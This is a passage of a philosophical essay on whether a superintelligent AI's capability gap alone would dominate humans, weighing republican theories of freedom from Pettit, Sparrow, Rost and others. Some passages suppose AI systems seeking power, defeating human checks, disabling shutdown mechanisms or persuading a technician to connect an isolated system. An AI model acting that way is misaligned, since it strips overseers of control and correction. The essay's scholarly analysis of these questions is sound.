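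### Whether the link is conceptual or factual

Even if great ability nearly always brings power over people, it might not do so by definition. The chess engine and the hermit show that ability in general doesn't imply power over anyone. Superintelligence is a harder case, because it presumably outperforms humans at persuasion, negotiation and military strategy. Being good at persuasion means being good at affecting what people think and do, so one might conclude that a superintelligence has power over people by definition.

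Having a skill is different from being in a position to use it. The best negotiator in the world keeps her skill when she is alone on an island, but has nobody to persuade. A superintelligence on a computer with no connection to anything would be in a similar position. Power over people requires access to them as well as skill, and access depends on how people and machines are arranged. Greater ability therefore doesn't guarantee power by itself, though it would very reliably lead to power for a system with many connections to the world.

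A system that can only give advice has an intermediate kind of access. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI oracle that affects a person only through the messages it sends her. On this account, any acceptable measure of the oracle's power must be zero when the messages make no difference to what happens. If the person does whatever the oracle recommends, its measured power must equal that of a system that could act directly. Two equally capable oracles could therefore differ completely in power, depending on whether people follow their advice. The account also allows for messages that foreclose options without changing what happens. A false report that a road is closed might do this to someone who wasn't going to take it.

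A defender of the view that the gap subordinates humans can accept all this with little change to the view. The AI system in the bare case is on Earth and could disable the networks that people rely on, so examples about hermits and chess engines don't apply to it. It is like the machine in Case B, except that it never chooses any of the 400 outcomes that would take an option away. The defender does have to drop the claim that the gap produces power over people by itself, since it does so only with access. Case C also shows that access can produce such power without any gap. In the bare case, the gap multiplies what the system could do with its access and makes the system harder for anyone to stop.

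One could object that the 400 outcomes shouldn't count if the machine is certain never to choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Katz in which Columbus sails around the Americas without landing. Many people would hesitate to call this European domination, but it is much harder to deny that Columbus would have had power over the people on shore, because he could have changed their options by landing.

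Power over people's options depends on what an agent can do, and a disposition affects what it is likely to do. Someone who hates water and never goes near it may still be able to swim. If the machine's design made it unable to choose any of the 400 outcomes, Case B would become Case A. But a strong preference against choosing them, even a permanent one, leaves the machine able to choose them. Being able but not disposed to act is therefore enough for power over people's options, although it may not be enough to wrong anyone.

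### Help that the system could withhold

The definition of power over options covers adding them as well as taking them away. Suppose the machine could cure a woman's arthritis and so add five options to the ten she has. Her options depend on whether it cures her, so it has power over them even if it can't remove any of the ten. A machine in Case A therefore has to be unable to help as well as unable to harm, which is even less likely for a very able machine. Even one that was superior only at proving theorems could decide whether mathematicians saw the proofs.

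Refusing to help isn't interference in Pettit's sense, because it leaves the woman's existing options as they were. A republican can therefore agree that the machine has power over her options but deny that it dominates her. Kolodny, as Pettit quotes him, instead thinks that interference is always either invading someone's body or property or leaving her choices worse than she is entitled to. On that view, a refusal could count as interference if she had a right to the help, as a patient may have against the doctor on duty. It's far from obvious that anyone would have such a right against an AI system.

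Whether a person depends on a machine is a separate question from whether it interferes with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Pansardi's suggestion that one agent's power over another may consist in controlling resources the other can't get otherwise. Lovett made a similar point about how much someone would lose by leaving a relationship, since an employee who could easily find an equally good job doesn't depend much on her boss. Similarly, a surgeon on holiday could help thousands of people with bad hips, but she has hardly any power over them because they can go to other surgeons.

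A large capability gap removes this protection. If the system can do many things that nobody else can, people who want those things can get them only from the system. A wider gap means there are more such things, so the size of the gap is directly relevant here, as it wasn't in the three numerical cases. I think this gives the defender a better argument than the system's ability to do damage does, since even a weak machine may be able to do damage if it has the right key.

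The argument also risks proving too much. A great novelist who may or may not write another book controls something her readers can't get from anyone else, but that doesn't make them her inferiors. Philosophers call a similar difficulty for theories of domination "cheap domination", meaning that under a theory's definition, domination is so common in ordinary life that it no longer seems worth complaining about. A standard example is being able to take the last seat in a café before someone else does. A natural response is to count only very important options, such as where to live. These would clearly include a cure for a fatal disease, but probably not another novel.

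It also matters whether the system has helped before. If it has never cured anyone, people lose nothing when it continues to do nothing. But if it had treated everyone for twenty years and the hospitals had closed, stopping would take away an option people had built their lives around. Doing this intentionally would look very much like interference.

Even then, people might change their behaviour in the hope of being helped. A health ministry could drop plans to regulate AI because it thought the system might share a cure with a friendly government, even though the system had asked for nothing and promised nothing. Pettit describes submission in terms of fear and gratitude, but hope of future benefits seems able to have the same effect.

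### When AI systems gain power

Bales discusses the step from ability to power over people, assuming that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing. He asks whether humans would lose power as a result and distinguishes three ways this could happen.

Domination, as Bales uses the term, means that AI systems have illegitimate power over humans, so a basketball coach who directs players with their consent and for their good does not dominate them. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social connections. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

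Bales gives the most careful version of the reply that greater ability is harmless without power over people. Domination requires someone to be dominated, Bales argues, but one agent can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients will be able to do more as well. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because resources such as money and technology are useful for almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect them to seek the power to do things. The argument that somebody must lose power whenever AI systems gain it is therefore invalid, because it switches between the two meanings of "power".

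Bales then considers better arguments that AI systems might want power over humans, either to use their labour or to prevent them from switching the systems off or building rivals. But he thinks these arguments depend on a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Weaker systems could not gain power over humans, and stronger ones would have little use for human workers and little reason to fear human resistance. Force also might not be the best method, because humans could retaliate with AI systems of their own, and trade could be safer and use fewer resources.

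The point about the Goldilocks zone makes the bare case more plausible. A system vastly more able than any human could leave people alone because it had nothing to gain from controlling them, rather than out of respect for them.

"Power to" could also disempower people even if an AI system never tried to control them. A system that wanted as many resources as possible might take those that people need, whether or not it had any use for human labour. Bales thinks the danger is greatest if the system's goals cover long periods and large scales, because it would then always have a use for more resources. A system with modest goals would probably need only modest resources. He considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such far-reaching goals, but he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

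Bales's most interesting example comes close to Case A. Humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. Everyday life on Earth might be no worse than before, but Bales describes humanity as disenfranchised because it has no say in most of what happens in the galaxy. He admits that some people would deny that this is disempowerment, and thinks the answer depends partly on how bad the situation is. The example differs from Case A because humans who might otherwise have settled other planets can no longer do so. If they could never have left the Earth anyway, they would have the same options as before and would lose only their share of influence over the galaxy as a whole.

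Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme amounts of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He mostly sets aside power that AI systems have but never exercise, which is the only kind at issue when the systems are merely more capable than humans. He considers it relatively clear that AI systems would dominate humans through such unexercised power if they controlled crucial military and economic systems and used them to gain wealth and political power, and he notes that Sparrow thinks people should want to avoid even that. But AI systems in that position would already have acquired far more than ability. Bales also allows that they might still lack power over humans, because AI systems that cared about human flourishing might set up institutions to restrain the others.

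## Whether an unused power to interfere already dominates

Kolodny, at least as Icardi reads him, thinks that an unused power to interfere puts nobody beneath anyone else. Republican theorists think that it already makes people unfree. Their main example is a slave whose master is kind. If they are right, an AI system could dominate everyone without commanding or interfering with anyone.

### The kindly master and the loose rein

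In Mounk's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes a slave whose master is gentle, lets him do almost anything, and is so gullible that the slave can easily fool him. The Romans considered even this slave unfree, because he could do what he wanted only with the master's permission.

Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, explains how Pettit uses the "lucky slave", whose owner leaves him alone, to argue against the theory that freedom is simply the absence of interference. The theory implies that this slave is free. Pettit considers that absurd and rejects the theory.

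Pettit compares the slave to a bridled horse on a free rein, an image that Shand (2014) repeats in a review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*. The horse chooses its own path, but the rider can tighten the reins whenever he wants. Pettit also gives the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes as it wished, and the colonists still objected.

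Isaiah Berlin, who defined freedom as non-interference, argued that a free person needs every door to be open, including the doors she doesn't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes. Pettit calls this "standby" control because, even when the doorkeeper does nothing, she gets through only if he lets her.

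Victoria Costa, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, objects to the view that domination requires actual or attempted interference. On that view, nobody dominates women who avoid interference by ingratiating themselves with powerful men or staying out of their way, even though these women arrange their lives around what the men could do.

The example of the slave is persuasive, but it is less clear why. The master's power comes from law, courts and neighbours would help him use it, and he can sell the slave. Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, says that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", so one can agree that the slave is unfree without agreeing that the master's unused capacity is the whole reason. The AI system in the bare case has no legal title to anyone, and some theorists think that power without such backing does not dominate. The horse is a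 closer match to the AI case because the rider's hold on it is physical.

### Arbitrary and uncontrolled power

Pettit's 1997 definition of domination has three conditions, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has:

- a capacity to interfere
- on an arbitrary basis
- in choices that the other agent could make.

Suppose a landlord can evict a tenant at a day's notice. He has the capacity to interfere because he can change the locks. He can do so on an arbitrary basis, since he can act whenever he likes without having to consider what the tenant needs or thinks. And staying in the flat is a choice she could otherwise make. He doesn't dominate her with respect to living on the Moon, because she couldn't live there anyway. Similarly, a superintelligence that could block journeys to other stars would not dominate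 people in that respect if they had no means of making them.

The word "arbitrary" was misleading because it suggests that power stops being arbitrary when its holder has good reasons for using it. A landlord who evicted only violent tenants might then seem to dominate nobody. Pettit had meant that the landlord's power is arbitrary unless something forces the landlord to respect the tenants' interests, as the tenants would describe them. By 2012 he preferred to call dominating power "uncontrolled". He still warns against confusing an arbitrary power to interfere with a power to interfere arbitrarily. A king who could do whatever he liked would have an arbitrary power to interfere even if he never made an unreasonable decision.

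Interference can also occur without domination. A man who wants to drink less might give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and make her promise to return it only at a day's notice. If she refuses to hand it over at once, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions. The kindly master's slave has no way to instruct him, even though the master never interferes.

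According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that to count as control, a check must come from outside the powerful agent, and must remove or replace the option of interfering or keep the agent from considering it. Restraint from within is enough only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. In the interview with Mounk, Pettit recalls being shocked by the power he had over students when he began teaching in America. He told them that if they ever felt he had treated them unfairly, an independent examiner would look at the matter. This gave the students some control over his power if the university would have held him to it, but if he could have withdrawn the offer, they were still relying on his good nature.

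However, checks need not be perfect to prevent domination. Under Pettit's 2024 definition, a dominating agent can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger". Laws against assault leave people physically able to hit each other, but make it risky. Pettit even thinks that fear of losing other people's esteem can sometimes be enough to keep a rich person from imposing his will on others.

### The eyeball test

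Pettit uses an "eyeball test" to decide how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to someone who has the power to interfere with them. The test concerns the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking their minds, moving house and changing jobs. It allows large inequalities elsewhere. One citizen may travel by private plane and another by bus, so long as neither has to fear the other.

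The test is whether people have reason to be afraid, whether or not they feel it. A shy man who always looks at the floor still passes if he has nothing to fear from his neighbours. A worker whose boss can dismiss her at will fails, even if she is brave enough to stare him down.

Outward signs of rank can also mislead. When Mounk was a student at Cambridge, the fellows ate at a raised table and walked across lawns closed to students, but his supervisor encouraged him to disagree about anything. At a German theatre where he later worked, everyone used the informal word for "you", but he didn't dare contradict the director even about football. The director could presumably do more harm to his career than the fellows, and Pettit's test is meant to pick out that sort of reason to hold back.

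### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies this theory to the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to ensure that superintelligent systems remain sympathetic to people. He starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970 about a future in which computers had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow argues that solving the Friendly AI problem would not make people free. In outline, his argument is:

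1. A superintelligent system would be able to interfere in people's choices.
2. It could use its superior intelligence to defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they cannot check it, whatever it wants.
4. People are unfree if an agent dominates them.
5. So a superintelligent system would make people unfree, even if it were friendly.

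None of the premises is about the system's goals, so making those goals friendlier doesn't affect the conclusion. Sparrow applies the argument to people who merely live alongside such a system as well as to people it rules, so it also covers a gap in capability by itself.

Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so a friendly system that would interfere only in people's interests would still have arbitrary power over them. Using power in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it when they disagreed.

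Sparrow sums up the republican requirement as power being "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must listen to the people affected and justify what they do in terms those people accept. If the justification fails to convince, people must be able to stop them. For governments, the ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow them.

A friendly system might meet half of this requirement. It could act as an executive, asking people what they wanted, following their debates and carrying out their decisions. Sparrow grants that AI can often be a tool for people's own ends. But even if a system held a referendum on every question and always respected the result, it would do so only because it chose to, and people would have no way to compel it. Sparrow draws the same conclusion about a system certain never to turn against people, although he admits that this case pushes republican intuitions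 to their limits.

Sparrow concludes that people would be the system's pets. A dog may roam the house freely, but only for as long as its owner likes. Owners also buy pets, feed them and decide when they may go out, though, and none of this is part of the bare case. People in the bare case are more like foxes in a city. Nobody owns the foxes or tells them where to go, and they find their own food, but the city council could get rid of them if it decided to. Sparrow's argument has to apply to the foxes as well as the dog, and it does if domination requires only capacity without control.

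Sparrow also uses the eyeball test. He points out that AI systems are unlikely to have eyeballs, and that looking into their security cameras would not reassure anyone. People would have a strong incentive to pander to the system to keep it from turning against them, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He treats the test mainly as a sign of whether people feel dominated, and assumes that such feelings are usually accurate.

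Pettit's version of the eyeball test, which asks whether people have good reason for fear or deference, is less favourable to Sparrow's conclusion. If the system's goodwill might lapse, people have good reason for both. But if its goodwill were completely reliable and did not depend on how anyone behaved, people would have little reason to fear it and nothing to gain by pandering to it. A republican could insist that they would still be at its mercy, but that claim would rest on the definition of domination, without independent support from the eyeball test.

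If freedom is non-interference, as Berlin held, then domination alone does not make people unfree, and a friendly AI system that left everyone alone would leave them as free as before. Sparrow suspects that this theory's cultural influence explains why researchers have written much more about making AI friendly than about its power. He adds that the theory suits the companies and donors who fund some of the research, though this does not bear on whether it is true.

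Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk that AI research will produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept being a superintelligence's pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Whether domination by a kind system would be bad for people at all is a further question.

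### What superior intelligence adds

Sparrow assumes that a superintelligent system could defeat every human check. He takes this premise from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls it "an article of faith" in the literature on superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for it. That is fair in a reply to people who already believe it. The Friendly AI problem arises because they expect the system to be beyond human control, and Sparrow shows them what that implies for freedom. But a reader who doesn't share the belief has no reason yet to accept his conclusion.

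The argument depends on this premise. Two AI systems could be equally capable, both far beyond any human, while only one has a shutdown mechanism that people control and that the system cannot disable, evade or talk them out of using. The capability gap is the same, but on Pettit's theory people have a control over that system that they lack over the other. So the gap leads to domination only by removing people's control, and "the gap alone" means the gap plus the absence of an effective check.

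A defender may answer that no such mechanism is possible. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and human weakness, and no definition of domination can establish it. The kindly master's slave gives some reason for caution. He can easily outwit his master but is still a slave, because the master's power does not depend on winning arguments with him, so outwitting someone is not always enough to escape their control. Superintelligence would, however, be a much greater advantage than the slave's cleverness, and it would cover engineering and strategy as well as deception.

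Pettit's dominating agent can interfere with little difficulty or danger, so people could reduce domination by making interference difficult or dangerous for the agent, even if they couldn't make it impossible. Sparrow's conclusion therefore holds in full only if the system could avoid every serious penalty that people could impose, as well as every barrier. This might be easier for a machine than for a human tyrant in one way, because many familiar penalties, such as prison or disgrace, might not deter it.

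### Bounded and radical gaps

Rost argues for a claim close to the one Sparrow borrows. Rost calls the capability gap between an agent and its overseers bounded if the overseers can still judge the agent's performance for themselves, well enough for the usual checks to work, and radical if they no longer can. Rost does not assume a sharp threshold between the two.

The gap in capability between central bankers and legislators is limited. Most legislators know much less about monetary policy, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent of one another. If a bank explains its reasoning badly, the legislature can still summon its governor or appoint someone else. Even a Roman dictator, who had full authority in an emergency, could serve at most six months and lived among people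 who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

Rost argues that under a radical gap in capability such checks fail together, because understanding an agent's reasons, evaluating its results and contesting its decisions all require people to assess the agent independently. Once people can no longer do that, having several checks no longer helps much.

Rost therefore holds that a radically superior system "structurally" has an uncontrolled capacity for arbitrary interference. When an ordinary institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it, for instance by changing its mandate, strengthening its oversight or replacing its officials. Rost says this prescription "loses its target" if the source of domination is the capability gap. A legal right to override the system would not help people who could not exercise it, and if the gap is also permanent, they could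 not wait for it to close.

Rost's example is a system with a limited governing role, but this part of the analysis also applies quite well to a capability gap alone. A system that makes no decisions on anyone's behalf has no such decisions to justify publicly, so Rost's worry about justifications that citizens cannot understand largely disappears. The worry about domination remains, because on Pettit's theory domination depends on what the system could do to people, not on whether it holds an office.

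The paper is a conceptual analysis. Rost compares accounts of existing institutions with a hypothetical system, and does not measure how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap grows. The conclusion also depends heavily on the definition of "radical". If a gap counts as radical only when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, it's hardly surprising that those checks fail under a radical gap. Rost mostly assumes the point people would want settled, that a superintelligent system would be radically superior in this sense.

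Rost does answer a different charge of circularity, that a superhuman governor was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for central banks, courts and emergency powers. This shows that not everything fails them, but it does not show that superior intelligence must defeat oversight.

Being unable to judge a system is also different from being unable to stop it. Someone who cannot follow a chess engine's moves can still switch off the computer. Rost would say that a superintelligent system could prevent this, and rejects the suggestion that it might be unable to get around its constraints because that would contradict the assumption about how capable it is. So Rost's analysis, like Sparrow's, relies on an assumption about ability. But Rost is more cautious than Sparrow about what follows. Pettit developed his theory for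 agents of roughly comparable intelligence, and Rost thinks new theory is needed to decide what control could mean without that comparability. Rost also leaves open whether several AI systems could check one another.

### A capacity still to be acquired

Even a superintelligent system might need months of work, a lot of money and access to many computers before it could interfere much with anyone. One could object that until then it has only a chance of acquiring the capacity to interfere.

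The distant civilisation without ships was only a risk to people on Earth, because it did not yet have the power to interfere with them. Pettit uses this distinction between having the power and possibly gaining it to answer Kolodny, who accuses republicans of complaining that a powerful agent treats people badly in some possible world. In both cases, people should worry more the likelier they are to suffer harm. But if the agent already has the power, they also have a complaint, no matter how unlikely the harm is.

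An employee's boss might be able to dismiss her this afternoon. A rich investor might be able to dismiss her too, but only after persuading the firm's owners to sell. She is under the boss's power, whereas the investor only poses a risk to her, because the owners can refuse.

A power can be ready in the relevant sense even if it takes time to use. A plantation owner who lived overseas, and whose orders took weeks to arrive by ship, dominated the people he enslaved as surely as one who lived on the plantation. He only had to write a letter, and he could count on his overseer to obey. His power was ready because every remaining step was either up to him or would reliably follow.

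Republican theorists use a similar standard for groups. A class of students could throw their professor out if they all acted together, but an ordinary class does not dominate her, because no student can expect the others to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet is more vulnerable, because each diner can expect the other diners and the staff to help remove him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Frank Lovett would call these diners a "latent team", since they are effectively organised even if they have never spoken to each other.

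So a capacity that takes time to use can already be a capacity to interfere, provided the agent can take the remaining steps at will, without needing resources or access that other people could effectively refuse. This standard goes slightly beyond what Pettit says, but it fits his requirement that interference involve little difficulty or danger. It also makes readiness a matter of degree. A system that would probably be caught and shut down while gathering computers would be more like the investor than the plantation owner.

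The system in the bare case can, by stipulation, already disable any network and outwit any government, so the objection does not apply to it. A system of equal intelligence on an isolated computer is harder to classify. If it needs a technician to connect it to the internet, and the technician might well refuse, it does not yet have the power to interfere. But if it could talk any technician into connecting it, it could take that step at will, and people would already be under its power before it was connected.

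## Whether raw ability dominates without social backing

If Pettit and Sparrow are right, an unchecked power to interfere is enough for domination, even if its holder never uses it. This seems to cover far too much, because it implies that nobody who lives among other people has ever been free. A large man who passes a small one on an empty street could knock him down, so he would dominate the small man until they had passed each other. Groups would dominate individuals in the same way. The 999 neighbours of a woman in a town of 1,000 can form about 166 million different groups of three, most of which could overpower her.

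This objection from excess is awkward for anyone who worries about the AI system in the bare case. A false principle can't show that the system dominates people, but if the principle is true, people already have millions of masters, and it is hard to see why one more should matter much.

### Three kind masters

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) develops the objection with the example of a slave who has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him on her own, but any two together are. Suppose one wants to interfere and the other two are kind and refuse to help. The slave is then at the mercy of each kind master, since either could join the hostile one simply by changing her mind.

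Simpson then supposes that all three masters are kind. Interference would now take two changes of mind instead of one, but he thinks the masters still dominate the slave. It would still make sense for the slave to flatter them, and Pettit regards having to flatter the powerful as a mark of unfreedom. Only the masters' kindness holds them back, and Pettit does not count kindness as control.

Simpson's realistic version concerns a Dalit, a member of the group that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He is young and strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any single attacker. If an angry Brahmin looks for help attacking him, the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders refusing. But suppose that everyone in the village has come to reject caste, and he draws his water without thinking about danger. The villagers could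 still kill him if they changed their minds together, and only their convictions stop them. Simpson sees no reason why the villagers' convictions should make this man free if a master's kindness does not make a slave free.

One could reply that domination needs a single dominator. Kolodny once suggested a test that captures this idea, without endorsing it: imagine that one agent decides to interfere, keep everyone else's decisions as they are, and see whether the interference happens. By this test, none of the three kind masters dominates the slave. But Simpson points out that, by the same test, the citizens on whom Pettit relies to control the state have no power either. A state strong enough to protect citizens from each other is strong enough to dominate them, so Pettit needs citizens who can vote, protest and in the last resort rebel. No individual can carry out a revolution alone, so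 the test can detect the citizens' power only if we imagine them deciding to act together. If we allow that, they also have the power to attack any one of their number. So either nothing controls the state, which dominates everyone, or the other citizens dominate each citizen.

Simpson concludes that people can be free even though they rely on other people's virtue. If he is right, an AI system that is firmly enough committed to leaving people alone might not make them unfree, though he writes about citizens and doesn't discuss AI.

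The system needs no partners, so it is closer to Kramer's gentle giant than to the three masters. Simpson says in a note that such a giant would be no obstacle to republican freedom if he didn't exist, as is true for us, or if the state could protect people from him, as in Lilliput. In the bare case, the system would be a giant from which no state could protect people. Whether it would take away any freedom that people otherwise have depends on whether republicans can answer the objection about groups.

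### When a crowd has power

Frank Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson in 2019. Laborde (2024) summarises their reply in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, writing that a group that has not yet formed dominates someone only if it meets conditions of "will convergence, awareness and strategy". Roughly, the members must want the same thing, know that they do and have a way of acting on it. Most of the town's 166 million groups of three fail all of these conditions.

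Pettit defends the reply again in *Domination and Subordination* against Kolodny, who asks whether a person would suffer encroachment if everyone else turned against her. Kolodny thinks she plausibly would, and that republicans must therefore regard domination as inescapable. Pettit answers that such a group might form, but no agent yet has the power to interfere. Diners who would help each other throw a homeless man out of a restaurant do have that power, because each can count on the rest. If each wrongly believed that the others would object, Pettit would say that they didn't dominate him. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint and that the diners will probably discover their mistake. Pettit grants that they may, but thinks this only makes it likely that domination will begin.

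The reply implies that the Dalit's reformed neighbours do not dominate him. More awkwardly, it also implies that a slave is unfree under one kind master but not under three who are powerless individually, even though he has some reason to flatter his masters in both cases. Pettit can point to a real difference, though one that might not comfort the slave, which is that flattery keeps one master from using a power he already has, whereas it keeps three from acquiring that power together.

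Simpson also argues that groups can have powers before they form. If someone asks whether the holidaymakers on a beach can save a swimmer in trouble, the true answer is yes, even before anyone has linked arms to make a human chain. By the same reasoning, it seems, they have the power to drown him. But a person on the beach can expect strangers to join a rescue and to stop an attempted drowning. That difference in expectations is also what matters in the restaurant, so Pettit could accept that the holidaymakers have the power to save the swimmer but deny that they have the power to drown him.

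To explain how citizens can control the state without dominating each other, Pettit distinguishes plan-making bodies from plan-taking teams. A local council is a plan-making body because it can work out what to do in situations nobody foresaw. The lifeguards it hires are a plan-taking team, with set responses to a short list of emergencies. Citizens resemble the lifeguards because they have procedures for voting out a government or challenging a law, but no joint plan for persecuting a particular person. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but this does not enable them to attack cyclists together. Kolodny replies that the citizens would only have to stop restraining the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit answers that they have no plan for stopping together either. This answer is less reassuring when a majority already hates a minority, since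 the majority can use an ordinary election to vote for a party that promises persecution.

None of these replies clears the AI system of the charge of domination. It is a single agent that knows what it can do and passes Kolodny's test without anyone's help. It is also an extreme example of a plan-maker, because it can devise a response to almost any situation. Republicans can therefore dismiss nearly all of the 166 million groups and still object to the AI system. Many weaker AI systems that could overpower people only by acting together would be more like the diners, and whether they dominated people would depend largely on whether each could count on the others.

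### Likely and unlikely interference

Some critics of republicanism, including Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, think people's freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a system that was almost certain to leave people alone would barely reduce their freedom. Republicans usually answer, Laborde reports, that a slave could then become free by making his master less likely to interfere.

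Suppose a master has a 10% chance of interfering in any given month, and the slave reduces it to 1% by flattering him. The slave's chance of getting through a year without interference rises from 28% to 89%. On the probabilistic view he seems much freer, though he has spent the year flattering his master. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have a better response than accepting this, which is to count combinations of options as well as single ones. The slave has lost some combinations, because he can speak his mind or keep his master's favour, but probably not both.

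This response applies well to a capability gap without social backing. If the AI system would leave people alone whatever they said or did, they would not have to give up any option to keep it friendly, and Carter and Kramer would find very little unfreedom. If it might react badly to being criticised or regulated, people would lose combinations of options even if it had never interfered with anyone.

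Pettit distinguishes a power that an agent already has from one that it might acquire, and Laborde adds an intermediate category, which she calls contingent domination. A police officer who wants to terrorise a Black man, for example, may or may not find colleagues willing to cover for him. The law forbids what he wants to do, but local prejudice may get him out of trouble. Laborde thinks the man is unfree in proportion to the probability that the officer will have the support he needs. An AI system that could overpower people only with human collaborators would fit this category. The system in the bare case doesn't, because it needs no collaborators.

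Laborde also thinks that people at risk may be the best judges of such probabilities. Figures for the average citizen understate the danger young men from certain neighbourhoods face, and Black parents in the United States pass on detailed knowledge of how to survive an encounter with the police. She requires that people's beliefs rest on evidence that isn't false and that they can share with others. Nobody has comparable experience of living alongside a superintelligent system, so at first nobody could estimate the risk this way.

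Gerald Gaus tests the republican position at its weakest point with the example of a retired Soviet general who keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in Ukraine through the 1990s because he enjoys maintaining them. The general has no wish to launch them, and Gaus has never heard of him. Gaus accepts that he himself was less safe than he thought, but finds it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave up his hobby.

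Republicans could avoid this conclusion by requiring that the parties take each other's actions into account, as Lovett's early theory did and as Christopher McCammon does, according to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*. The paper rejects this requirement because people can be dominated through manipulation they never notice, and because they would have reason to change their plans if they learned about the general. It therefore accepts that the general makes people unfree and treats this as evidence of weak institutions. Inspectors should have found the missiles, and better defences would make them less dangerous. Paul Sagar thinks it implausible that OPEC makes everybody unfree merely by being able to raise the price of oil. The paper similarly replies that republicans should accept that it does and look for ways to regulate world markets.

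Gaus's example is less troubling for the claim that a superintelligent system would dominate people. The general in the example can only blow places up, whereas the system could block one woman's job application and leave everyone else alone, which makes it more like a master. People would also presumably know about the system. But *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* recommends treating such threats as a guide to reform, and reform requires an institution that could address them. If no institution could restrain the system, the only remedy would be not to build it.

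### Invasion and hierarchy

Kolodny draws a different lesson from the objection from excess. He thinks the republican concern with domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two separate complaints. People want protection against invasion of their bodies and property, and they also object to having others set above them. The first complaint applies to a stranger whose missiles threaten people's lives, and it is sensible to ask how likely he is to launch them. The second applies to the slave of a kindly master, who may have little to fear but is plainly his master's inferior.

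If Kolodny is right, the worry about the bare case splits in the same way, into a concern about security and a concern about hierarchy. The first is about how likely the system is to attack people, and making the system reliable enough would resolve it. The second is about whether people rank below the system. People would have no further complaint about merely being exposed to its will.

Pettit denies that he has confused anything. He argues that the words "master" and "despot" refer to people with power over others, and that such people come to rank higher once everyone knows about their power. Their victims, he says, mainly complain of being vulnerable to them. He illustrates the disagreement with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Nora would no longer be subordinated if Torvald had only goodwill towards her and regretted the power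 the law gives him over her. Pettit thinks she would still be dominated, and that only something outside Torvald's will, such as a change in the law, could free her. He compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them.

Nora does seem to have a complaint even if Torvald means her well and she expects no harm from him. This is evidence for Pettit's view. But Torvald's power comes from the law, as the slaveholder's does. Nora might be objecting to living under laws that put husbands in charge of wives, and an AI system in the bare case has no such laws backing it.

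### The mugger in the park

Dorothea Gädeke, a republican who disagrees with Pettit on this point, holds that domination requires social backing. Icardi explains her view with the example of a mugger with a gun in a park. It seems wrong that he dominates everyone he could shoot. But if he dominates only the person he aims at, domination is hard to distinguish from interference. Gädeke resolves this by asking where his power comes from.

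According to Gädeke, only robust power dominates. A mugger who has merely found someone alone in a quiet corner has opportunistic power, which will vanish when a passer-by arrives, and others will stop and punish him. But if he is a man attacking a woman in a society whose norms favour men over women, his power is robust, because it is part of how the society works. Pettit disagrees, and says in a note that a mugger can dominate his victim through opportunistic power.

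Gädeke, as Kolodny quotes her, argues that opportunistic power resting on "purely agent-relative resources" is not domination because it expresses no asymmetry of status. Agent-relative resources are those an agent has independently of any social position, such as a gun, a strong arm or a quick mind. The superior ability of an AI system seems to be a clear example.

Gädeke's view provides the strongest theoretical argument that a gap in capability alone would not subordinate anyone. Someone who accepts it can grant that an AI system could interfere with anyone at will and still deny that the system dominates them, because no law or custom gives it a higher standing than theirs. The argument doesn't require that the system be isolated or well-meaning, or that people be able to stop it.

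Laborde's theory also seems to support the argument, but her reason for requiring social backing does not apply to an agent strong enough to subject others alone. She defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will". Slaveholders can expect help from other slaveholders and need not fear prosecution, whereas muggers in a well-run country can expect neither help nor impunity. She requires social backing because few human beings can subject others by personal strength alone. She sets the gentle giant aside as a fantasy, and allows in a note that powerful states might dominate weaker ones without any supporting system of norms. She also describes domination as subjection to a human will, which is a separate ground for excluding a machine.

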